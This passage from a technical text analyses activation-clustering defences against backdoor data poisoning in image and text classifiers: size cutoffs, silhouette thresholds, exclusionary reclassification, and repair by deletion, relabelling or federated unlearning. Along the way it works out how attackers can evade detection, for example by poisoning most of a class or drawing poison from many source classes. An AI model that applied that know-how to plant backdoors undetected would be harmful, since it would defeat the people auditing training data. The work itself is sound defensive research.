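If more than half of a class is poisoned and two-means separates the examples correctly, the smaller cluster is the clean one, so the rule can only flag the wrong cluster. Raising the cutoff makes this worse, because the defender would then delete the clean examples and keep the poisoned ones.

If the clustering separates poisoned from clean examples perfectly and the cutoff is 35 percent, the defender flags the poison when it makes up less than 35 percent of the class. Between 35 and 65 percent, both clusters are too large to flag. Above 65 percent, the clean cluster falls below the cutoff, so the defender flags all the clean examples and none of the poison.

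An attacker who wants poisoned examples to make up 65 percent of the target class must poison 18.6 percent of a dataset with ten equal classes, but only 4.3 percent of one with 43. Suppose each of 43 classes has 1,000 images and the attacker relabels 2,150 images from other classes, or 5 percent of the dataset, as the target class. The target class then contains 1,000 clean images and 2,150 poisoned ones. The clean images form the smaller cluster, with 32 percent of the class, so deleting that cluster would remove every genuine example.

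The low AUC in the MNIST test at 55 percent poison shows that two-means separated the two groups almost perfectly. A defender who knew to flag the larger cluster would have caught nearly all the poison, but the sizes alone give no reason to do so. When exactly half the class is poisoned, as in Tamang's CIFAR-10 runs, a perfect split produces equal clusters, so size can't show which one to remove.

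A poisoned majority did not cause the same collapse on traffic signs. Guo and colleagues used 16 classes of German signs and a trigger made of faint vertical stripes. At a poison share of 55 percent, the average AUC was still 0.869, compared with 0.001 on MNIST. In many of these tests, two-means must have left enough poison with the clean signs to make the mostly poisoned cluster the smaller one, so the rule picked the right cluster. A defender can't rely on such an imperfect split, and the poison left with the clean signs would have remained in the training data.

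Such large attacks also change the class sizes. In Tamang's CIFAR-10 runs at a poisoning rate of 10 percent, the target class grew from 5,000 to 10,000 images, while the other nine shrank to an average of about 4,400. A defender who expected equal classes could have noticed this by counting the labels. But many real datasets have classes of very different sizes, and a defender who doesn't know how large each class should be may mistake a class enlarged by poison for a naturally common one.

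## Judging a split by its silhouette score

Relative cluster size doesn't measure how far apart the clusters are. Chen and colleagues also propose a test using the silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples lie to their own cluster than to the other one.

### How the score works

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced the score as a way to judge the result of any clustering algorithm. For one example, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the other cluster. The example's silhouette is

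$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A value near 1 means the example lies much closer to its own cluster than to the other, and a value near 0 means it lies about equally far from both. A negative value means the example would fit better in the other cluster. The silhouette score of the whole split is the average of these values over all examples.

In the earlier one-dimensional class, the correct split puts the five clean examples, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, in one cluster and the two poisoned ones, at 10 and 11, in the other.

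| Example | $a$ | $b$ | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 8.5 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 6.5 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |
| 11 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |

The average is 0.76. For comparison, suppose a clean class has six examples at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and two-means splits it in the middle. The examples are evenly spaced, yet the split scores 0.51. The defender therefore can't assume that a class without real groups scores zero, and needs to know what score to expect from one.

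The score takes more computing than counting the examples in each cluster, but far less than retraining a network. It uses the distance between every pair of examples in a class, and a class of 5,000 has about 12.5 million pairs. TrojanVision uses scikit-learn's Python function *silhouette_score*, which can estimate the average from a random sample.

### From a score to a verdict

Under the rule that Chen and colleagues propose, the defender treats a class as clean if its score is low, because two clusters fit it badly. If the score is high, the class probably contains two real groups, and the defender treats the smaller one as poison. Choosing the smaller group assumes that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class.

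Unlike the size rule, this rule doesn't require the defender to guess the largest share of the data that an attacker could have poisoned, but it does need a threshold for a high score. Chen and colleagues would ideally set the threshold by measuring the scores of clean, trusted data, though relying on such data gives up the method's main advantage over earlier defences. If none is available, they recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

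The defender needs a threshold because they can't tell whether a class has one group or two by comparing silhouette scores. Rousseeuw chose the number of clusters with the highest average score. But $b$ is a distance to another cluster, so the score is undefined when there is only one, and the defender has no one-cluster score to compare with the two-cluster score.

A single outlier can also produce a high score. In Rousseeuw's example, seven objects are identical and an eighth lies far away. Splitting off the eighth gives an average score of 0.88, and Rousseeuw warns against accepting a high average without looking at what produced it. In a training set, the outlier could be a single corrupted image.

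More generally, a natural subgroup of a clean class can score just as high as a poison cluster of the same size.

### The thresholds on the 2018 classes

Chen and colleagues report silhouette scores for the same ten pairs of poisoned and clean classes that they used to test relative size.

| Class | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| MNIST 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
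| MNIST 3 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 4 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| MNIST 5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 7, 8 and 9 merged | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Speed-limit signs | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The next table counts the classes that score at or above each threshold.

| Threshold | Poisoned classes flagged | Clean classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
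| 0.10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.12 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.15 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.20 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At the lower end of the recommended range, the rule misses the poisoned warning signs and flags three clean classes. At the upper end, it flags no clean classes but misses three poisoned ones: the digit 2, the speed-limit signs and the warning signs. The best threshold in the range is 0.12, which misses two poisoned classes and flags no clean ones, but a defender in 2018 could only have found it by already knowing which classes were poisoned. No threshold sorts all 20 classes correctly, but a relative-size cutoff between 29 and 30 percent does.

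Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold in this range may make mistakes. They add that poisoned classes scored consistently higher than the same classes without poison, which would let a defender who has trusted data choose a better threshold. But in their table, the warning signs score 0.09 both with and without poison, and the difference is only 0.02 for the digit 2 and the speed-limit signs. The table has one score for each class, so we can't tell whether a difference that small would remain if the network were retrained.

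The silhouette score failed on the warning signs. Two-means had separated the poisoned examples perfectly, but the score was no higher than for the clean class. A split can evidently be good without having a high silhouette score.

TrojanVision's default combines a silhouette threshold of 0.1 with the 35 percent size cutoff. The size cutoff alone flags all ten poisoned classes from 2018 and two clean ones, the digit 4 and the merged digits. Adding the silhouette threshold clears the clean digit 4 but not the clean merged digits. It also causes the default to miss the poisoned warning signs and possibly the poisoned digit 2, whose rounded score is exactly 0.1.

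### Why the scores are so low

A common rule of thumb treats silhouette scores above 0.25 as weak evidence of real groups, above 0.5 as reasonable evidence and above 0.7 as strong evidence. Only two of the ten poisoned classes score above 0.25, although two-means separated the poison almost perfectly.

A rough calculation accounts for most of this. Chen and colleagues reduced the activations to ten dimensions with ICA, and scikit-learn's *FastICA* by default rescales every direction to a variance of 1. Each direction then contributes 2 to the average squared distance between two random examples. The calculation uses the square root of that average as the typical distance, which is only approximately right.

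Start with a clean class that forms a bell-shaped cloud, cut in half through its centre. Along the direction of the cut, the averages of the halves lie 1.6 apart, and each half keeps a variance of 0.36. The other nine directions are unaffected. The average squared distance is therefore $2 \times 9.36$, or about 18.7, within a half, and about 21.3 between the halves. The score is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{18.7}{21.3}} \approx 0.06$$

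Now suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and that the separation is as clean as it can be, so that all the variance along the line between the two groups comes from the gap between them. Rescaling fixes that variance at 1, so the squared gap must equal $1/(\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon))$. The other nine directions add 18 to every squared distance, both within and between the groups. If the poisoned and clean examples vary equally in those directions, the score is

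$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{18}{18 + \dfrac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}}$$

| Class | Poison share | Rough calculation | Reported in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clean classes | 0% | 0.06 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Film reviews | 9% | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Seven digit classes and speed-limit signs | 15% | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.33 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The gap between the two clusters lies along only one of the ten directions. Ordinary variation in the other nine keeps the examples within each cluster far apart, so even perfect separation raises the silhouette score very little.

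The calculation predicts the approximate size of the scores but not how much they vary between classes. The eight classes with 15 percent poison average 0.19, close to the predicted 0.17, but individual classes range from 0.10 to 0.33. The bell-curve assumption is probably one reason. If most examples are near the centre of the class and a few are very far away, the variance is still 1 but the typical distance within a cluster is shorter, which raises the score.

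Under the formula, the score also falls as the poison share rises, which makes heavier poisoning harder for defenders to detect. With more poison in the class, a smaller gap produces the same variance, so rescaling shrinks the gap. At a share of 36 percent, the predicted score is 0.10, within the range of the clean classes from 2018. The silhouette rule was supposed to work without a size limit, but a silhouette threshold might well have failed in the MNIST test of Guo and colleagues, where a size cutoff missed an almost perfect split at that same share.

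When the poisoned share is very small, the formula predicts a high score, but two-means often fails to isolate the poison. The split then reflects natural variation, and the score stays low.

### Why a threshold does not transfer

The same calculation can be repeated for other numbers of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Clean class | 9% poison | 15% poison | 29% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
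| 6 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

In two dimensions, a threshold of 0.15 would flag every class, including the clean ones. In fourteen dimensions, it would detect poisoning only at the smallest of the three poison shares. A defender who changed the number of dimensions would therefore need a new threshold, even if the clustering worked equally well.

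The type of reduction also matters. Rousseeuw points out that multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the silhouettes unchanged, but FastICA rescales each direction separately, which can change them. Suppose the widest of ten PCA directions has four times the variance of each of the others. If two-means splits a clean class along that direction, the score is 0.06 with FastICA but 0.18 with PCA, which is above the highest threshold that Chen and colleagues recommend. If the variance along that direction comes entirely from the gap between clean examples and a 9 percent share of poison, the score is 0.23 with FastICA and 0.48 with PCA.

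The recommended silhouette score range of 0.10 to 0.15 applies to activations reduced to ten rescaled dimensions and to the proportions of poisoned data used in the 2018 experiments. A defender who uses PCA, the default in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, has no particular reason to adopt this range.

Other researchers have chosen very different thresholds. *FL-PBM* (2026) is a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It applies PCA to each class, fits a Gaussian mixture with two components, and treats the smaller cluster as suspicious only if the silhouette score exceeds 0.9. A score that high typically means that examples are more than ten times as far from the other cluster as from their own. The highest score of any of the ten poisoned classes in the 2018 experiments was 0.33, so this threshold would have missed them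 all.

### Scores with very little poison

Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, measured silhouette scores for a backdoor attack that needs few poisoned examples. Its trigger makes an almost invisible change to the image frequencies to which a network is most sensitive. They poisoned 0.4 or 1 percent of a ten-class dataset, which is about 4 or 9 percent of the target class. They computed the scores after reducing each class to two PCA dimensions.

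| Network | Dataset poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Target class | Nine clean classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 99.4% | 0.322 | 0.318 to 0.363 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.4% | 91.0% | 0.321 | 0.311 to 0.357 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4% | 95.4% | 0.307 | 0.309 to 0.343 |

The backdoors worked, but the target class never stood out by its silhouette score. In the ResNet-50, it had the lowest score of all ten classes. Hammoud and Ghanem also found that neither cluster in the target class was noticeably smaller than the other, so comparing cluster sizes would not have identified it either.

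All 30 scores are more than twice the upper threshold from 2018. A defender who applied that threshold would have flagged all 30 classes across the three networks, although 27 were clean. Hammoud and Ghanem instead compared the classes and looked for an unusually high score. This is a more sensible way to use silhouettes, because the other classes went through the same network and dimensionality reduction. The comparison would not work if the attacker poisoned every class, as in Chen and colleagues' own MNIST attack.

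The scores are about what classes without any groups would produce, so two-means was probably cutting single clouds of points in half. The rough calculation gives a score of 0.28 for a round bell-shaped cloud in two dimensions, and about 0.33 for one whose second direction has 70 percent of the variance of the first.

However, this was a hard test for activation clustering. Only a small share of the examples was poisoned, and reducing the activations to two PCA dimensions before clustering may have discarded the difference between poisoned and clean examples. Ten dimensions might have preserved more of it, though the three-dimensional plots didn't show separate clusters either.

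### A missed patch attack

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested activation clustering and four other backdoor defences. For activation clustering, they flagged a class if its silhouette score exceeded 0.15 and its smaller cluster was a "significant minority", for which they give no figure. They studied quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits to make it smaller and faster. They planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and in another on German traffic signs, using a white 3-by-3-pixel patch and a dataset poisoning rate of 10 percent. They tested each network at full precision (32 bits) and with weights reduced to 8 and 4 bits.

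In Pandey and Ye's study, activation clustering missed the backdoor on both datasets at every precision, including full 32-bit precision. At full precision, the attack success rate was 99.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 99.4 percent on the traffic signs, so a weak backdoor can't explain the failure. Of the five defences tested, only Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change that sends every input to one class, succeeded at full precision, although Pandey and Ye conclude that 8-bit quantization reduces the detection rate of all five to zero. The study therefore provides no evidence about how quantization affects activation clustering.

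The failure may have occurred because the defences had no poisoned examples to find. The written protocol gives each defence the network and a clean dataset, in keeping with a threat model in which the defender receives a finished network and has a small set of trusted examples. If the program followed the protocol, any class that activation clustering flagged would have been a false alarm that the study counted as a success.

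The method might have failed even on the poisoned training data. At this poisoning rate, poison makes up about half of the target class on CIFAR-10, and by the rough calculation a perfect split at that share would score only 0.10. On the traffic signs, poison would make up about four fifths of a class of average size, so the smaller cluster would be the clean one. Pandey and Ye also don't mention reducing the activations to ten dimensions before clustering. If they skipped that step, a threshold taken from ten ICA dimensions would have little meaning.

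They say they used standard settings from the original papers and that more tuning might have recovered some detections, but argue that few defenders would have the resources for it. The complaint is fair for the silhouette rule, because tuning its threshold properly requires examples of clean and poisoned classes from the same set-up.

### The gap statistic

Chen and colleagues also tried a measure that can compare one cluster with two. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the gap statistic, which compares a clustering of the real data with clusterings of artificial data that contain no groups. For $k$ clusters, it is

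$$\text{Gap}(k) = E^*[\log W_k] - \log W_k$$

where $W_k$ measures how widely the examples scatter within their clusters and $E^*$ is the average over the artificial datasets. Splitting any data in two reduces the scatter. If the split reduces it much more in the real data than in the artificial data, two clusters describe the class better than one.

Chen and colleagues report that this was largely unsuccessful, but give no figures or reason. It should have suited the defender's problem, because the artificial data provide the baseline that the silhouette lacks.

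One possible reason is that the differences are again small in ten rescaled dimensions. The total variance is 10, and cutting a bell-shaped cloud in half removes 0.64 of it, or 6.4 percent. Isolating the poison perfectly removes at most 1, or 10 percent, whatever share of the class it makes up. If the artificial data are spread evenly along each direction, halving them removes 7.5 percent, which is only slightly different from either figure. Clean classes with natural subgroups could easily exceed 7.5 percent, since splitting two tight groups of clean examples also removes up to 10 percent. The gap statistic would then correctly indicate two clusters, but the defender would still not know whether one of them was poison.

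## Judging a cluster by retraining without it, and repairing the model

Cluster sizes and silhouette scores describe the shape of a split and ignore what the examples show. Chen and colleagues use that content in their remaining test, exclusionary reclassification. A poisoned stop sign is still a picture of a stop sign, so a network that has never learned the trigger should recognise it as one. The defender proceeds as follows:

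1. Remove the suspect cluster from the training data.
2. Train a new network on the rest.
3. Classify the removed examples with the new network.
4. Count the examples that the new network classifies as their given label ($l$), and those it classifies as the most common other class ($p$).
5. Divide the first count by the second.

$$\text{ExRe score} = \frac{l}{p}$$

If the score is below a threshold $T$, the defender treats the cluster as poison and the most common other class as its source class. Chen and colleagues recommend $T = 1$.

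Suppose the suspect cluster holds 500 images labelled "speed limit". The new network classifies 470 of them as stop signs, 10 as speed limits and 20 as other signs. The score is 10/470, or about 0.02, so the cluster is poison and its source class is stop signs. A clean cluster might hold 2,000 images labelled "warning sign". If the new network classifies 1,840 of them as warning signs, 90 as speed limits and 70 as other signs, the score is 1,840/90, or about 20.

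### The 2018 results

Chen and colleagues applied the test to the ten pairs of poisoned and clean classes that they used for the other two rules.

| Class | Poisoned: given label | Poisoned: source class | Poisoned: score | Clean: given label | Clean: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 1% | 90% | 0.01 | 96% | 15.18 |
| MNIST 1 | 0% | 98% | 0 | 91% | 8.92 |
| MNIST 2 | 1% | 98% | 0.01 | 97% | 8.35 |
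| MNIST 3 | 1% | 94% | 0.01 | 89% | 6.49 |
| MNIST 4 | 0% | 92% | 0 | 86% | 15.47 |
| MNIST 5 | 0% | 97% | 0 | 57% | 9.40 |
| MNIST 7, 8 and 9 merged | 5% | 90% | 0.01 | 62% | 23.74 |
| Speed-limit signs | 0% | 45% | 0.13 | 75% | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 1% | 99% | 0 | 100% | 5.83 |
| Negative film reviews | 5% | 95% | 0.01 | 100% | 315.5 |

The poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and the clean ones at least 3.54, so any threshold between those values sorts all 20 correctly. The size rule had a much narrower margin, and the silhouette rule had none.

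Several scores don't fit the percentages beside them. In the clean class of 2s, the new network gave 97 percent of the excluded images their own label, which leaves about 3 percent for all other classes. The score should then be around 30 or higher, but the paper gives 8.35. The percentages alone still lead to the same verdicts. They imply scores of at most about 0.06 for the poisoned clusters and at least 1.3 for the clean ones, though 1.3 is much closer to the threshold than 3.54 is.

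The new network also assigned at least 90 percent of the excluded examples to their source class in nine of the ten poisoned classes. The exception was the speed-limit class, where it classified only 45 percent as stop signs, the source class.

### Why the authors preferred it, and what it costs

Chen and colleagues concluded that exclusionary reclassification was the best of their automatic tests. The defender does not have to guess how much of a class an attacker could have poisoned, and the test suggests the correct label for the poisoned examples, which the defender can use to repair the model.

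Judging a cluster this way requires at least one more training run. The MNIST network in the 2018 paper took 80 epochs, or passes through the data, to train from scratch. Checking one cluster from each of the ten classes would take ten runs and about 800 epochs, and a dataset with 43 classes would need 43 runs. The defender could save time by removing all the suspect clusters together and training once. But if the suspects are the smaller clusters of every class, this would discard about 40 percent of the clean data, going by the paper's cluster sizes.

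IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox makes the retraining test optional and applies it only to clusters that a simpler rule has already marked as suspicious. Retraining can therefore clear a cluster that was wrongly marked, but it can't find poison that the simpler rule missed. TrojanVision offers four rules for judging clusters, none of which involves retraining.

The defender also has to remove the right cluster. Suppose two-means perfectly separates 5,000 real speed-limit signs from 500 poisoned stop signs, and the defender removes the 5,000. The new network then learns "speed limit" only from stop signs with stickers, so it will probably classify the removed signs as something else, and the clean cluster will get a low score. If the defender tests both clusters, both will look poisoned. This is an inference from how the test works, and the 2018 experiments do not include scores for the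 larger cluster of a poisoned class.

### Clusters that mix poison and clean examples

In 2018, two-means separated the poison almost perfectly, so the excluded clusters contained hardly any clean examples. With a less accurate split, the score measures something slightly different. If the new network classifies nearly all the clean examples as their label and nearly all the poison as one source class, then

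$$\frac{l}{p} \approx \frac{\text{clean examples in the cluster}}{\text{poisoned examples in the cluster}}$$

With a threshold of 1, the defender therefore flags the cluster only if most of it is poison.

*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021), IBM's patent on the method, reports that on traffic signs the system identified all the poison but also marked 10 percent of the clean images as poison. In a class with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, the suspect cluster would contain 500 of each, and its score would be close to 1, making it a borderline case.

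Chan and Ong's CIFAR-10 attacks produced worse splits. The cluster with 481 poisoned images and about 1,330 clean ones would score about 2.8. It would pass the test, and the defender would return the poisoned images to the training data. Retraining would probably have cancelled six of the ten correct alarms from a 35 percent size cutoff, because those six clusters were mostly clean. Chan and Ong measured the splits but did not run the test, so these scores are estimates.

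A threshold of 3 would catch the cluster that scored 2.8. It would still clear every clean cluster from 2018 if the published scores are right, but if the published percentages are right instead, it could flag the clean 5s and the clean merged digits.

### Poison left in the training data

The test assumes that the new network has not learned the backdoor. If two-means leaves enough poison in the other cluster, the new network learns the trigger from those examples and gives the excluded poison its false label. When the cluster contains only poison from one source class, and the backdoor still works on a share $a$ of it, the score is

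$$\frac{l}{p} = \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The cluster passes as clean once the backdoor works on more than half of the excluded examples. Suppose an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class and two-means puts 250 in each cluster. If the 250 left in the training set are enough for an attack success rate of 90 percent, the retrained network gives 225 of the excluded poisoned images their false label and 25 their true one. The score is then 225/25 = 9, so the cluster looks clean.

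The amount of poison needed to plant a working backdoor varies. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Tran and colleagues, some attacks worked with 5 percent poison, but others fell short of a success rate of about 90 percent at that level and reached it with 10 percent.

A backdoor can survive even when a detector catches most of the poison. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a different kind of filter, built for datasets of images and text. In the paper's main tests, the filter caught 91.3 percent of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP. A model trained after removing only the detected poison still had an attack success rate of 79.0 percent, compared with 1.6 percent when all the poison was removed.

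They did not test exclusionary reclassification, and their models match images to text instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes. But if the attack still succeeded on 79 percent of the excluded poison, a cluster made up entirely of poison would score about 3.8 and be cleared.

### Poison from many source classes

Only the most common other class counts towards $p$, so poison from many source classes raises the score. If the new network gives a share $a$ of the excluded poison its false label and spreads the rest evenly over $k$ source classes, the score is

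$$\frac{l}{p} = \frac{ka}{1-a}$$

With a threshold of 1, the defender flags the cluster only if $a$ is below $1/(k+1)$. That limit is 50 percent for one source class, 10 percent for nine and 2.3 percent for 42.

This matters little if the new network has not learned the trigger, because $l$ is then close to zero. Tamang's CIFAR-10 networks, trained without poison, assigned 3.9 percent of triggered images to the target class. With nine source classes, that error rate gives a score of about 0.37, well below 1. With 42 source classes, the same error rate would give a score of 1.7, and the poisoned cluster would be judged clean, although a good traffic-sign classifier may make fewer such errors.

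The 2018 experiments used poison from fewer sources. The merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s contained poison made from 4s, 5s and 6s, and the new network gave only 5 percent of it the false label. Even if the largest source made up just a third of the correctly recognised poison, the score would be about 0.17. The class of warning signs, which had poison from two sources, also scored far below 1.

### Clean clusters that the new network misreads

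Removing a cluster also takes away examples that the new network needs to learn the class. Suppose a dataset has only 60 images of one traffic sign, and two-means splits them into 28 and 32. After training on the 32, the new network might recognise 11 of the removed images, classify 13 as a similar sign and spread the other four across other classes. The score would be 11/13, or about 0.85, and the defender would wrongly flag the cluster as poisoned.

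Large classes can have the same problem if the split follows a natural subgroup. In a class that merges aeroplanes and dogs, two-means might put all the dogs in one cluster. A network retrained without that cluster would have no examples linking dogs to the class and might classify them as cats. The score would then be close to zero, and the cluster would look like poisoned examples taken from the cat class.

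Neither example comes from an experiment, but the 2018 results show slight signs of this effect. The new network recognised only 57 percent of the excluded clean 5s and 62 percent of the excluded images from the merged digit class, compared with at least 75 percent in the other eight clean classes. Both clusters passed because the errors were apparently spread over several classes.

The score is undefined when $p$ is zero, which happens only when the new network predicts the existing label of every excluded example, so the defender can treat the cluster as clean. Checking whether $l < Tp$ gives the same verdict without dividing. Very high scores add little information beyond the verdict. In a cluster of 600 examples, one error gives a score of 599, and two errors in the same class give 299.

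Poison with correct labels passes the test because the test detects only wrong labels, which is why *Jigsaw Puzzle* omits it. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) describes a related procedure that uses the network's loss, a measure of how badly its output fits the label. The defender trains on a small set of data assumed to be clean, adds the clusters with the lowest loss, retrains and scores the remaining clusters again. Clusters unlike the assumed clean data end up with the highest loss. The defender can stop after adding a fixed share of the clusters, or look for clusters that change the loss by an unusual amount when added.

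### Looking at the clusters

Before deleting anything, a person can check what a suspect cluster contains. Chen and colleagues suggest averaging the images in each cluster, or shrinking them and arranging them in a mosaic. In the poisoned class of 0s, one cluster's average showed a 0 and the other's showed a 9. The mosaic of the suspect speed-limit cluster showed many stop signs with Post-it notes.

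Averaging a cluster's images works well for handwritten digits, which are centred and similar in size. In ordinary photographs, objects appear in different places, so the average is likely to be a blur. A trigger in a fixed position could still stand out, but one that differs between images would not. A mosaic avoids the blur by showing the pictures separately, and can also reveal a cluster that mixes poisoned and clean examples. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox can produce these mosaics, along with three-dimensional plots of the clusters.

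For the film reviews, Chen and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They filtered out words common across the whole dataset, then extracted two topics of six words from each cluster. The larger cluster's topics included "bad" and "dull", as expected of negative reviews. The smaller cluster's topics included "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature, "travelerthehorse". Reading a few of its reviews confirmed that they were positive reviews labelled negative.

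### Deleting the poison and retraining

The simplest repair is to delete the poisoned examples and train a new network. A defender who has used exclusionary reclassification on a single cluster already has such a network. Tran and colleagues did one round of deletion using spectral signatures, and their retrained networks performed about as well on both ordinary and triggered images as networks trained on clean data.

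Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, measured how much the choice of deleted images matters. Their detector, which needs 30 trusted images per class, caught over 99.5 percent of the poisoned images on average in each of three datasets. They trained new networks after deleting the images it flagged and, for comparison, after deleting either the same number of random images from each class or exactly the poisoned images. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the accuracy on clean images of the target class, in percent.

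| Deleted images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.6 / 92.6 | 66.5 / 74.8 | 59.6 / 67.6 |
| Flagged by the detector | 0.5 / 93.0 | 0.1 / 86.3 | 0.1 / 85.8 |
| Exactly the poison | 1.1 / 95.3 | 0.2 / 89.9 | 1.1 / 88.2 |

Deleting the flagged images removed the backdoor. Random deletion left it working in most cases, so the benefit did not come from training on less data. However, accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower after deleting the flagged images than after deleting only the poison. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that figure could miss the drop.

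On average, the detector flagged about 2 percent of the clean images in CIFAR-10. If all of these were in the target class, that class lost about a fifth of its clean images.

### Relabelling the poison and training further

Chen and colleagues also propose a faster repair. The defender relabels the poisoned examples with their source class and continues training the existing network on them. Because the triggered images now have correct labels, the network learns to ignore the trigger.

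Repairing the MNIST model took 14 epochs on the relabelled images alone, while training from scratch took 80 epochs on the full dataset. Each repair epoch also took less computing because it covered fewer images. If the relabelled images made up a third of the data, the 14 epochs would take about as much computing as five epochs on the full dataset.

In a test with 33 percent poison, the error rate for each digit was between 31.3 and 35.2 percent before the repair and between 0 and 1.6 percent after it. These rates cover clean and poisoned test images together. The average before the repair was 33.3 percent, as expected if a third of the test images carried the trigger and it nearly always worked. If a third did carry it, the repaired network misclassified at most about 5 percent of the triggered images of any digit, even if all its remaining errors were on those images.

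The MNIST attack was a favourable case for this repair because its poison was made from all ten digits, so the relabelled images included every class. In the road-sign attack, the relabelled images would all be stop signs, and training only on them could make the network misclassify other signs as stop signs. Mixing in examples from other classes should reduce this risk, but Chen and colleagues report repair results only for MNIST.

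Relabelling also depends more on correct detection than deletion does, because deleting a clean speed-limit sign only wastes one example, while relabelling it as a stop sign adds an error to the training data. If the poison comes from three equally common source classes, giving the whole cluster one source label mislabels two thirds of it. The defender could instead label each example with the new network's prediction, or ask a person. In IBM's patent, a user looks at the averaged images, confirms that the cluster is poison and supplies the correct label.

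The patent also describes a check on the repair, in which the system trains on 80 percent of the relabelled examples and tests on the other 20 percent, continuing until the error rate is low enough. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has similar functions, with a default target of at most 1 percent for the backdoor success rate and a default limit of 50 training epochs. Such a check covers only the poison the defender found, so a second backdoor with a different trigger could go unnoticed.

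### Unlearning in federated training

In federated learning, participants keep their data private, so a central server can't delete or relabel poisoned examples. *SCRUB-FL* uses flagged examples to repair the shared model without collecting them.

In each training round, every participant's software flags the smaller cluster of each class, along with outliers found by spectral signatures. It trains a small generator, a network that produces artificial images resembling the flagged ones, and sends the generator's weights to the server with the usual model update. The server averages the generators. When training is over, it uses the result to produce 1,000 artificial images and trains the shared model for ten more epochs to minimise

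$$L = 3L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{preserve}}$$

The first term pushes the model to give every class the same probability for an artificial image. The second keeps its classifications correct on 500 clean reference images.

The experiments used 100 participants, of whom 20 to 40 percent were malicious and poisoned 30 percent of their own data. The table gives averages over three kinds of attack and three shares of malicious participants.

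| Dataset | Attack success rate before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 4.0% | 81.7% | 77.9% |
| German traffic signs | 99.1% | 3.9% | 96.2% | 91.2% |

Activation clustering contributed fairly little to this result. On CIFAR-10, leaving it out raised the average attack success rate from 4.0 to 5.3 percent and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Leaving out spectral signatures raised the success rate to 5.8 percent and lowered accuracy by about seven points.

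Because the method always flags the smaller cluster, the generators learn largely from clean images, especially on honest participants' data. The study did not test generators trained on randomly chosen images, so it's unclear how much the flagging matters compared with the extra training. The 500 reference images also came from the test set, which may have slightly inflated the accuracy after repair.

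The method assumes that malicious participants run the flagging and generator training as instructed, although they control their own data. It also does less than relabelling, which trains the network to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign, while the forgetting term only makes its prediction uncertain. A low attack success rate shows that the model rarely gives the attacker's answer, but the model may still fail to recognise the stop sign.

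## Clean-label attacks

In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has the correct label. An attacker might paste yellow squares onto speed-limit signs and leave the labels unchanged. Because the squares appear only on speed-limit signs in the training data, the network can learn to associate them with that class. It will then classify a stop sign with a square as a speed-limit sign, as in the dirty-label attack.

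A clean-label attack requires less access than a dirty-label attack, because the defender's staff can label the images. The attacker only has to get altered images into the dataset, for instance by posting them online for a developer to collect.

However, planting the backdoor is harder with clean labels. When a stop sign is labelled "speed limit", only the yellow square explains the label, so the network has to use it. A real speed-limit sign already shows a number that explains its label, so learning the square helps the network little. This is probably why, as Guo and colleagues note, clean-label attacks usually have to alter more of the data.

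The poisoned share of the target class also depends differently on the dataset poisoning rate, because altering existing images of the class doesn't make it larger. If the class makes up a share $q$ of the dataset and the attacker poisons a share $p$ of the dataset, the poisoned share of the class is $p/q$. Poisoning 1 percent of a dataset therefore means poisoning 10 percent of the target class if there are ten equally sized classes, and 43 percent if there are 43.

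### Visible triggers and faint changes

Some clean-label poisoned examples contain a visible trigger, like the speed-limit signs with yellow squares. A person who looked at one would find the label correct but could notice the square.

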